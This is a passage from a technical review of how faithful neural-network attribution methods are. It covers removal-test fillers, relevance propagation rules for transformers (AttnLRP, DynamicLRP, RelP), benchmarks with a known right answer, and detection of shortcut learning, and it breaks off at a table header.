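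*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version for linear models. With a zero filler, gradient times input and equivalent methods give the best rankings. With a filler that adds noise to a feature, Picard, Boissin and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best, but their proof has a sign error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so on average it raises every feature, and adding it first to the features with the largest weights makes the score rise fastest. The conclusion is correct if the noise lowers the features on average, as in the example here.

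One study tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, replacing removed pixels with 11 different fillers, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. Under deletion, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the filler. Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the network's own features. The steadier ranking may therefore reflect how soon each map brings the image back close to the training data. Earlier work had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a stable measure, but this result also depended on the filler.

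None of the existing fillers both removed information well and kept the images familiar. Picard and colleagues describe a case where generated content fails as a filler. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a faithful map marks the snow, but an image generator may replace it with more snow. This restores the evidence, so the map gets a bad score. Their own filler, an image optimised so that the network's last hidden layer outputs zeros, gave a better compromise, though each network needs a separate one.

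Two studies from 2026 show how much the filler matters in practice. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, explained a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. A transformer can leave a patch out of its computation altogether, so no filler is necessary. These are the areas under the deletion curve for 116 test scans:

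| Ranking | Black filler | White filler | Patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When patches were replaced with black ones, no method was clearly better than chance. Leaving patches out, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the soundest form of removal, showed differences between the methods. Gradient attention rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients, and Grad-CAM swapped ranks depending on the filler, but by less than the margin of error. The network was also right on only 57% of the scans.

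Møller and colleagues found more stable rankings. On ConvNeXt, an image classifier, three methods ranked in the same order whether removed pixels were replaced with noise, black or blur. But that ranking covers only three methods, and the top one was their own Ra-NEM, a network trained to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion with the same kinds of filler. Ra-NEM also had the highest average score across four classifiers, 0.494 against 0.455 for the runner-up. A high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness when a method was trained to do well on the test, since it may have learned how the classifier reacts to missing regions.

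*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) abandons removal tests for its medical images because the results varied with what replaced the removed parts, and a reference map confined to the annotated disease area did not reliably score best. The second finding is weaker evidence against the test, since the network may have used something outside that area.

### Why a map that ignores the class can do well

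Suppose a photograph shows only a dog, and its four patches contribute 6, 3, 0 and 0 to the logit for "dog" and 4, 2, 0 and 0 to the logit for "wolf". Maps for the two classes rank the patches identically, so both get the best possible deletion result for "dog". Any method that finds the dog will pass the deletion test, even if its map doesn't depend on the chosen class.

This changes when the image contains a second object. If the last two patches show a cat and contribute 5 and 4 to the "cat" score, a map that adds up the evidence for dog and cat ranks the patches 1, 3, 4, 2. Deleting them in that order gives "cat" scores of 9, 9, 4, 0 and 0, which average 4.4. Deleting them in the order given by a map made for "cat" would give 9, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.6.

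Poolpol and colleagues measured how well maps perform without class-specific information. They averaged each method's maps over all three classes and also tested attention maps, which never depend on the class. With patches left out, these maps had areas of 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.51 for a random order and 0.34 for the best class-specific maps.

A saliency map may score well without depending on the photograph at all. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) used a related test that crops the marked region, enlarges it and classifies it, with a penalty for large regions. A fixed box covering the central half of every ImageNet picture scored −0.09, where lower is better, while the best of the paper's trained methods scored −0.03 on the same images. The box probably did well because photographers tend to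 put their subject in the middle.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) adds a useful control for networks that label every pixel. It measures how much the scores outside the target change, as well as how much the target's score falls. For a classifier, the equivalent would be to delete the patches that rank highest for "dog" in a picture of a dog and a cat, and check that the score for "cat" stays about the same.

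## Relevance propagation in transformers and how it has been tested

Most of the LRP results in the earlier sections come from convolutional networks with ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, also multiply activations together and rescale them, and the LRP rules for ReLU layers do not cover these operations. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads in a transformer, but the rules now in use date from 2022 and later.

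### What attention and normalisation do to relevance

A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) as a vector. An attention head lets one token collect information from the others. It compares the token's query vector with the key vector of every token i, which gives a match strength mᵢ. Softmax turns the match strengths into attention weights pᵢ that add up to 1, by the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors vᵢ:

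y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the tokens' vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation.

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the logit, which is why the scores of gradient times input add up to the logit. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. If both factors double, their product quadruples, and the scores add up to twice the product. Layer normalisation turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1), so doubling the input doesn't change the output, and the scores add up to zero.

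Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived exactly how far gradient times input departs from conserving relevance. The share of relevance it preserves through layer normalisation is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance is preserved. In attention, the error depends on how closely the match strengths vary with the tokens' vectors. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the totals of gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output they should have equalled.

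### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation constant during the backward pass. Both operations are then linear for the input in question, and the basic LRP rule applies. For attention it becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that output token j gives to input token i. Programmers do not have to write this rule out. They tell the software not to differentiate through the two constants, then compute gradient times input as usual. Both rules conserve relevance, and the totals in the experiments stayed close to the output, with small gaps that probably come from biases.

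The drawback is that no relevance reaches the queries and keys. A token whose only role in a head is to direct attention to another token therefore receives no relevance through that head.

An insertion test on nine datasets supported the method. For text, the filler was an "unknown" token. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences, the area under the curve was 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.908 with both new rules. Most of the gain came from the layer normalisation rule, which reached 0.907 alone, compared with 0.855 for the attention rule alone. The normalisation rule helped more than the attention rule on all nine datasets. On longer film reviews from IMDB, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input.

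These early experiments applied LRP to only part of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the first implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks between them.

### Passing relevance through softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that ignoring queries and keys leaves out part of the model's computation. Their method sends relevance through every operation:

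- **Matrix products.** Each product pᵢvᵢ receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output, and the weight and the value get half each. Without the halving, the total relevance would double. The equal split agrees with Shapley values, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product.
- **Softmax.** With Rᵢ as the relevance of attention weight pᵢ, the match strength gets mᵢ × (Rᵢ − pᵢ × Σₖ Rₖ).
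- **Layer normalisation and activation functions.** Relevance passes through unchanged, which for normalisation amounts to holding the divisor constant.

To compare the rules, suppose two tokens have values 4 and 2 and match strengths 1.10 and 0. The attention weights are then ¾ and ¼, and the output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

| Method | Relevance of the values | Relevance of the match strengths | Total |
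|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, 0.5 | 0.41, 0 | 3.91 |
| Constant attention weights | 3, 0.5 | none | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5, 0.25 | 0.21, 0 | 1.96 |

AttnLRP sends a relevance of 1.75 into the softmax, but only 0.21 comes out. The rest goes to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term on the grounds that softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and they count the relevance in it as preserved. Under a stricter definition that counts only relevance reaching the input, conservation fails at this step.

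Two other rules force all the relevance through softmax. A match strength of zero can then receive relevance, and the next step backward divides by that zero. On LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, the relevance scores reached a magnitude of about 10¹⁵ and the maps looked like noise. With AttnLRP, or with attention weights treated as constants, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

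### AttnLRP's experiments

The main test set tokens or pixels to zero, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting logit curves. A larger area indicates a better attribution. The test was run on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, with 3,200 ImageNet photographs, and on LLaMa 2-7b with 4,000 samples each from IMDB and Wikipedia.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
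|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 4.71 | too costly | too costly |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
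| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, but the new attention rules explain little of its lead on photographs. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear and convolutional layers raised the older method's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the rest of AttnLRP added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues chose the combination of rules for vision transformers by running removal tests on the candidates, so the score on photographs partly reflects that tuning.

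The gain is larger on language models, and about half of it comes from outside attention. LLaMa's feed-forward blocks multiply two signals, one of which acts as a gate. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the older method with a rule that holds the gate constant. Switching only the attention rules to AttnLRP raised the IMDB result from 1.72 to 2.09, and switching the gate rule as well raised it to 2.50.

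A second test used questions from SQuAD v2 whose answers appear in an accompanying text, and checked whether the highest-scoring token was part of the answer. On Mixtral 8x7b, a model that sends each token to a few of its expert subnetworks, AttnLRP succeeded in 96% of cases, attention rollout with gradients in 91%, and holding attention weights constant in 50%. On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP and rollout tied at 94%. When the researchers compared all positively scored tokens with the answer, AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, had a higher overlap on Mixtral than AttnLRP (0.83 against 0.72). Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this test measures plausibility, since a model may legitimately use words outside the answer.

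They also checked some scores for hidden neurons by intervening on the model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave high relevance to a neuron that responds to text about cold. When the researchers switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one related to sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. They had used the relevance scores to find neurons that influence the output. But amplifying a neuron far beyond its normal range can change the output whatever its original role, so the example is weaker evidence about how much each neuron contributed to "Arctic".

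### Disagreement with leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both approaches with leave-one-out, which removes one feature, runs the model again and records the change in the output. Their first objection concerns the equal split between factors. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with the input (2, 3, 4), so that y is 24:

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
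|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function, yet AttnLRP's rule produces different explanations for them. Splitting the relevance once among all three factors would give each factor 8, so the problem comes from splitting it in stages.

To test how much this matters with real images, You et al. trained an attention network without softmax on small MNIST digits, to an accuracy of 85%. They calculated its output as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be independent of the implementation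 and still disagree with the effects of removing inputs. Ordinary attention applies softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them. The experiment therefore shows a flaw in the rule but does not measure the error it causes in a standard transformer.

The second experiment used a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. "Removal gap" is the same kind of measure used in AttnLRP's main test, and a larger gap is better.

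| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Treating attention weights as constant gave much better agreement with leave-one-out on the short sentences of SST and about equal agreement on IMDB. You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention layer by layer. Agreement improved most in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST, and they conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But the replacement also removes the equal split between weights and values, so the effects of the two rules cannot be separated in this experiment.

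Leave-one-out is a questionable standard here too. Its removal gap was smaller than that of either LRP method on both datasets, and about half as large on IMDB. A long review contains many words that express the same opinion, and deleting any one of them barely changes the model's output. Low agreement with leave-one-out may reflect this redundancy as much as an error in the relevance scores.

### Relevance for positions

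Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers encode position, either by adding a vector to each token at the start or by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that LRP methods discard the relevance that belongs to positions. If an entry of a token's vector is 3 and the position adds 1, a quarter of the relevance at that entry belongs to the position, and conservation fails if the map leaves it out. For rotations, their rule assigns half the relevance of each rotated query and key to position, and they collect this relevance separately in each layer.

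On LLaMa 2-7b with IMDB reviews, adding position relevance to AttnLRP raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.779 to 0.796. On DeiT, a family of vision transformers, removing low-ranked patches reduced the class score less with position relevance than with AttnLRP alone. When high-ranked patches were removed first, adding position relevance gave worse results in half of the comparisons.

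The last step of the calculation may matter as much as accounting for positions. Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive scores, so their final map cannot show evidence against a class. They also tested a version without the separate collection in each layer, which relies on this step. This version scored 0.759 on insertion with LLaMa, below plain AttnLRP. Accounting for positions evidently improves the ranking of tokens only if one also sums the scores this way.

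### Rules for operations instead of architectures

Software for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of each model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which avoids this by working on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that deep learning software keeps to compute gradients. DynamicLRP has relevance rules for 47 operations, such as additions and matrix products, and needs no model-specific code for any model built from them.

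The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients, but LRP can need other values too. For example, the derivative of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software keeps neither a nor b, but an LRP rule needs both to divide the relevance between them. When values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones this division. It follows the graph toward the input until it finds stored activations, recalculates the missing ones from them, and then completes the postponed steps. Its running time grows with the size of the network at the same rate as an ordinary backward pass.

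In 15 models for images, text and sound, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. All but one of the 25 missed operations were in Mamba, a language model without attention. Full coverage means that the calculation runs to the end, but its result may still be unfaithful.

For SQuAD v2 questions, the highest-scoring token lay within the labelled answer in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. The figures were 97.47% and 98.64% when measured against the model's own answer, which is more relevant to an explanation. The task may be easy for RoBERTa, which scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer. Connections that skip the blocks carry relevance straight back from that score to the token.

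On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both had a removal gap of 1.46, while gradient times input performed at chance. For this run, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the values, so the equal scores are not evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP reached 1.77, and Zennit, an established LRP library, reached 1.69.

Their rule for addition can give a positive score to a term that lowered the sum. It divides relevance in proportion to absolute size, so if 5 and −2 add up to 3, a relevance of 3 splits into 2.14 for the 5 and 0.86 for the −2. Bach and colleagues had already rejected this kind of division for linear models. Transformers add the output of every block to its input, so the rule applies throughout the network.

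### Finding circuits in language models

Researchers who study how language models work often want to know which internal components produce a behaviour, a set they call a circuit. The direct method is activation patching: run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure the change in the output. Since every component needs its own run, a faster approximation multiplies the difference in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient ρ, which is a component's relevance per unit of activation:

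estimated effect = (a in the second prompt − a in the first) × ρ

RelP treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, as Ali and colleagues do, and splits the relevance equally between the two sides of a gate.

One test of RelP used sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to A", where the model has to name the person who receives the object. The prompts came in pairs, with the two people swapped in the second prompt. Across 100 pairs and eight models, RelP's estimates matched the results of activation patching better than the gradient's did. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the gradient. In another test, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

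This is stronger evidence than a removal test on a saliency map, because activation patching directly measures the quantity that RelP estimates, in the same trained network. But it supports a narrower claim, because the sentences came from three templates and the scores describe a change between two prompts rather than the contribution of each input token to one output. RelP also cannot find a component whose only effect is to redirect attention, because it holds the attention weights constant.

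### Which older criticisms apply

The softmax can also saturate. When one token gets nearly all of the attention, small changes in the match strengths have almost no effect, and AttnLRP's rule gives the match strengths almost no relevance, even though they are why the token was selected. Half of the relevance still reaches the token through its value.

This problem is more severe in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral. Gibaru and Nyiri give the example of a network that sends an input z to the expert z + 1 if z is positive and to the expert 2z − 1 if it is negative. The output jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Just above zero, a relevance score describes the first expert but doesn't show that a tiny decrease in z would switch the input to the second.

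Sixt and colleagues' theorem about collapsing maps does not cover the basic or epsilon rule in a transformer, because the values and weights have both signs, so the relevance shares can be positive or negative. The gamma rule that Achtibat and colleagues chose is also far from the positive-only rule, with γ at 0.05 in the linear layers and 0.25 in the input convolution. But they also offer a positive-only version of the softmax rule for vision transformers, which comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. As with other signed rules, only measurement can show whether these maps keep information about the class.

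Weight randomisation would be one such measurement, but the randomisation tests on transformers described so far do not cover the new rules. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested integrated gradients on BERT, and *qZACH-ViT* tested its model's built-in maps and integrated gradients. The removal, question-answering and patching experiments cannot replace this test, because a map can highlight the answer to a question without depending on the last layers. The results of a randomisation test would also need careful interpretation, because transformers have skip connections like those that Binder and colleagues studied in a ResNet.

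Comparing two outputs of the intact model avoids that complication. For a language model, one could compute the maps for two competing next words, such as "Arctic" and "desert", and check whether they differ where the evidence for the two words differs. Ali et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. partly do this by explaining the difference between two outputs instead of a single logit. This removes the arbitrary component that all logits can share, but it does not show whether the separate maps would have been distinct.

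## Tests with a known right answer and trials in medicine

By designing the task or rewiring the network, an experimenter can know in advance which pixels could have affected the output, and can then check whether a saliency map is right. This test is more conclusive when some pixels have no connection to the output than when the task only seems to require looking at one object, because the right answer is then certain. In medicine, a radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but the network may have used other parts of the image.

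### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek, in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface and paired them with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A network has to look at that sphere to answer, so its pixels count as the correct attribution. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complicated. The tested network, which combines image features with an encoding of the question, answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly, and the comparison covers only those correct answers.

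Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. If the object's two pixels score 9 and 1, and two background pixels score 2 and 0, mass accuracy is 10/12, or 0.83. Rank accuracy is 1/2, because only one of the two highest-scoring pixels is on the object.

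| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best variant | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

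The best LRP variant used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, although Sixt and colleagues had shown that this rule produces maps that are insensitive to the last layers and the class. Arras and colleagues see a conflict with that work and with the 2018 randomisation tests, and suggest that this insensitivity may matter only in networks much deeper than their 12 layers. But Sixt and colleagues measured almost complete convergence in a six-layer network.

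The two results are compatible because the question enters the network during the forward pass. A new question changes the activations, and the positive-only rule depends on the activations, so the map can move to another object even if it is unaffected by the choice of output. Testing class sensitivity would require keeping a question such as "What colour is the sphere?" fixed and comparing the maps for "red" and "blue". The benchmark instead compares maps for different questions.

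The scores also overstate every method's performance to some degree, because Arras and colleagues used the right answers to choose each method's best settings. Integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black baseline, the one its inventors used. SmoothGrad lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy at the noise level its inventors recommend. The epsilon rule did very poorly when applied in all layers. Someone explaining a network without knowing the right answers could easily pick one of these worse settings.

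How the three colour channels are merged affects the result. Squared scores gave the best mass accuracy, but squaring concentrates a map without changing its ranking. If the object scores 3 and the background 1, mass accuracy is 0.75, and squaring raises it to 0.90. Rank accuracy is therefore the safer measure, and LRP ranks first on it too.

Grad-CAM's last-place result is harder to generalise. Arras and colleagues attribute it to the method's averaging of gradients over all locations, which is especially harmful when the question concerns one small object. They excluded the Grad-CAM maps that were entirely zero.

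The benchmark treats the target object as the right answer. Questions about colour help test this assumption, because the colour can be seen only on the object itself. Restricting the test to these questions hardly changed the scores of the best methods. When relevance on any object counted as correct, integrated gradients reached a mass accuracy of 0.97 and LRP 0.96, so most of their apparent errors fall on neighbouring objects. Some of these may not be errors, since a network may compare several objects to find the one in the question. It could also use an object's shadow, which the answer key leaves out. The benchmark therefore measures a map's accuracy only to the extent that the network solves the task in the expected way.

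### Photographs in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, made the right answer more certain by controlling the network's connections. They arranged four ImageNet photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, in a two-by-two grid. They then measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the photograph whose class they were explaining. Relevance spread evenly across the grid would score 0.25.

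In the simplest version, the network processes the whole grid at once, which still leaves the right answer uncertain. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog influenced the score for the first, so a map that marked both could have been faithful.

Grad-CAM marked the unconnected butterfly in their stricter test, DiFull, which processes each photograph separately so that the other three cannot influence the output. Two opposite corners show the same class, to reveal methods that highlight a class wherever it appears. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the team's 2023 extension, added LRP and deeper networks. Each test used 2,000 maps per method.

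| Method | Network sees the whole grid | Photographs disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, traced to the pixels | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients, stopped at the last convolutional layer | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | Good | Worse, because it marks both copies of the class |
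| LRP, positive-only rule in most convolutional layers | Best overall | Nearly perfect |

The near-perfect scores are almost automatic. A disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero, so any method that works backward by multiplying along the connections leaves that pixel blank. Guided backpropagation also passes. Each output is connected to only one photograph, so the maps for two different classes would both stay inside that photograph, however similar they were. DiFull can therefore reveal the effect of Grad-CAM's averaging, but it cannot detect insensitivity to the class. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot assess the map within the correct photograph.

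The ordinary grid also shows that much of the gap between methods comes from how far back through the network each one goes. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task. When integrated gradients stopped at the same layer, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM.

Integrated gradients also improved when Rao and colleagues blurred its pixel-level maps. With a blur 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels, it beat Grad-CAM on VGG-11. Blurring can help this much because nearby positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the right photograph receives scores of 6 and −3, and a wrong one receives 5 and −5. The right photograph has 6/11, or 55%, of the positive relevance. Averaging within each photograph gives 1.5 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, so the right one then has all of the positive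 relevance. The unblurred map already contained the right information at a coarse scale, but it wasn't visible in single pixels.

Blurring gradient-times-input maps helped on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which recentres the activations and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-11 removed the benefit.

LRP's first place depends on its settings. In the 2023 tests, the gamma rule located the right photograph poorly for γ up to 0.01 and well at higher values. According to the extended study, this is because a high γ suppresses negative contributions as LRP works back from the output, so the pixels keep the signs assigned near the output. The map then does well because the last layers separate the photographs, even though it leaves out negative contributions in earlier layers. The study also shows that one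 can rewrite a network, without changing its output, so that LRP gives high scores to pixels that have no influence on the output.

*Playing the Network Backward*, a later paper, confirms that resolution can distort a ranking. It tested whether the highest point of a map fell on the labelled object. If a method gives every pixel in a patch the same score, hundreds of pixels can tie for first place, and the usual software counts a success if any of them lies on the object. Picking one tied pixel at random removed most of the advantage of two such methods. When all maps had the same 16-pixel cells, the leading methods' scores moved closer together. The gamma rule and AttnLRP led on a vision transformer, while Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and the gamma rule led on ResNet-50. These tests measure overlap with objects, so they don't establish what the networks used.

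### Faults planted in the training data

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether maps help people find faults in a model. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell the birds from the dogs. The network classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

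One test used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps from 15 methods with two reference maps. The first reference map assigns all relevance to the background and none to the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The second weights the background by the map that the same method produces for that background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this one, and VarGrad scored highest.

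The paper concludes that the methods can identify the planted background, but two of them scored low on the stricter answer key, and the more lenient key partly measures a method's consistency with itself. The strict key may also be wrong in places, because the 97% accuracy doesn't prove that the network ignored the animals. The paper's baseline, random noise, scored almost zero. Maps from a network trained on ordinary backgrounds would be a harder comparison, because guided backpropagation tends to display much of the image whatever the network has learned, and would mark some background with either network.

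Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network that had learned the correct labels. The maps were similar for all methods, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. As with the label randomisation test, this does not necessarily mean that the maps are unfaithful, but it does make them of little use for finding bad labels.

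The study then put three of the methods in front of 54 people. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. These are the median ratings for three of the five models:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
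|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants who saw the model with planted backgrounds noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. When the maps came from integrated gradients, the model's median rating was the same as the normal model's. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. So a map can show a fault without changing the decision. These results concern how people use maps, and a more faithful map would not necessarily have helped them.

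Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2020 user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its answers on new images.

In the background experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up by Adebayo and others, examines the harder case of a user who does not know what the spurious signal is. The team again trained networks on artifacts it had chosen. The methods did not reliably reveal an unsuspected artifact, particularly one without a visible shape, such as a blurred background. A map can mark the background, but it cannot show whether the network responded to the blur or to the scenery. Attribution maps also marked artifacts that a network did not rely on. The same happened in 2026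 with watermarks that Clark and colleagues added to pictures of cats and dogs.

### Shortcuts that LRP helped to find

In other cases, however, a map did expose a fault that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports one such fault, involving the copyright tag on about a fifth of the horse photographs. LRP placed much of the relevance on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

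The map only suggested what to edit, and the edits proved the fault in the model. The classifier was also an older type, built on Fisher vectors (a way of summarising hand-designed image features), so the case supports LRP as a debugging aid but does not resolve the objections about deep networks.

Inspecting thousands of maps by hand is impractical, so the same team introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a relevance map for every image and groups the maps by similarity. A small cluster of maps with relevance concentrated in a corner might reveal a tag that appears in only some of the images.

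Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on five classification tasks with known shortcuts. In the simplest, called Squares, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background usually indicated the answer. In another, it had to recognise smiling faces, and pictures of smiling people usually had a more opaque watermark in the corner. Because medical datasets are often small, the researchers used only 1,000 training and validation images for most tasks, with as few as ten in each group that broke the pattern.

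SpRAy sorted the Squares images almost perfectly. On one version of the smiling task, it put 30 unsmiling faces into the group with opaque watermarks, but only six belonged there, and it missed four others that did. It produced no usable groups on the other version, or on a blond-hair task where the shortcut was gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand, already knowing what the shortcut was.

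Poor maps do not fully explain this failure, because individual relevance maps for the smiling task clearly showed the watermark, and worse-looking maps on Squares produced better clusters. SpRAy needs maps to be consistent within a group and different between groups, which is separate from whether each map is faithful. It also found patterns the researchers had not intended. In a set of breast tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class. The model could be using the bar as a shortcut, but confirming this would require an edit like the one made to the horse photographs.

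The study also tried to repair the networks. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut so rare combinations count as much as common ones. RR-ClArC learns to recognise the shortcut from labelled examples and penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer, has a teacher check whether the true class changed, and trains the network on the images where it did not.

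| Task | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true shortcut labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
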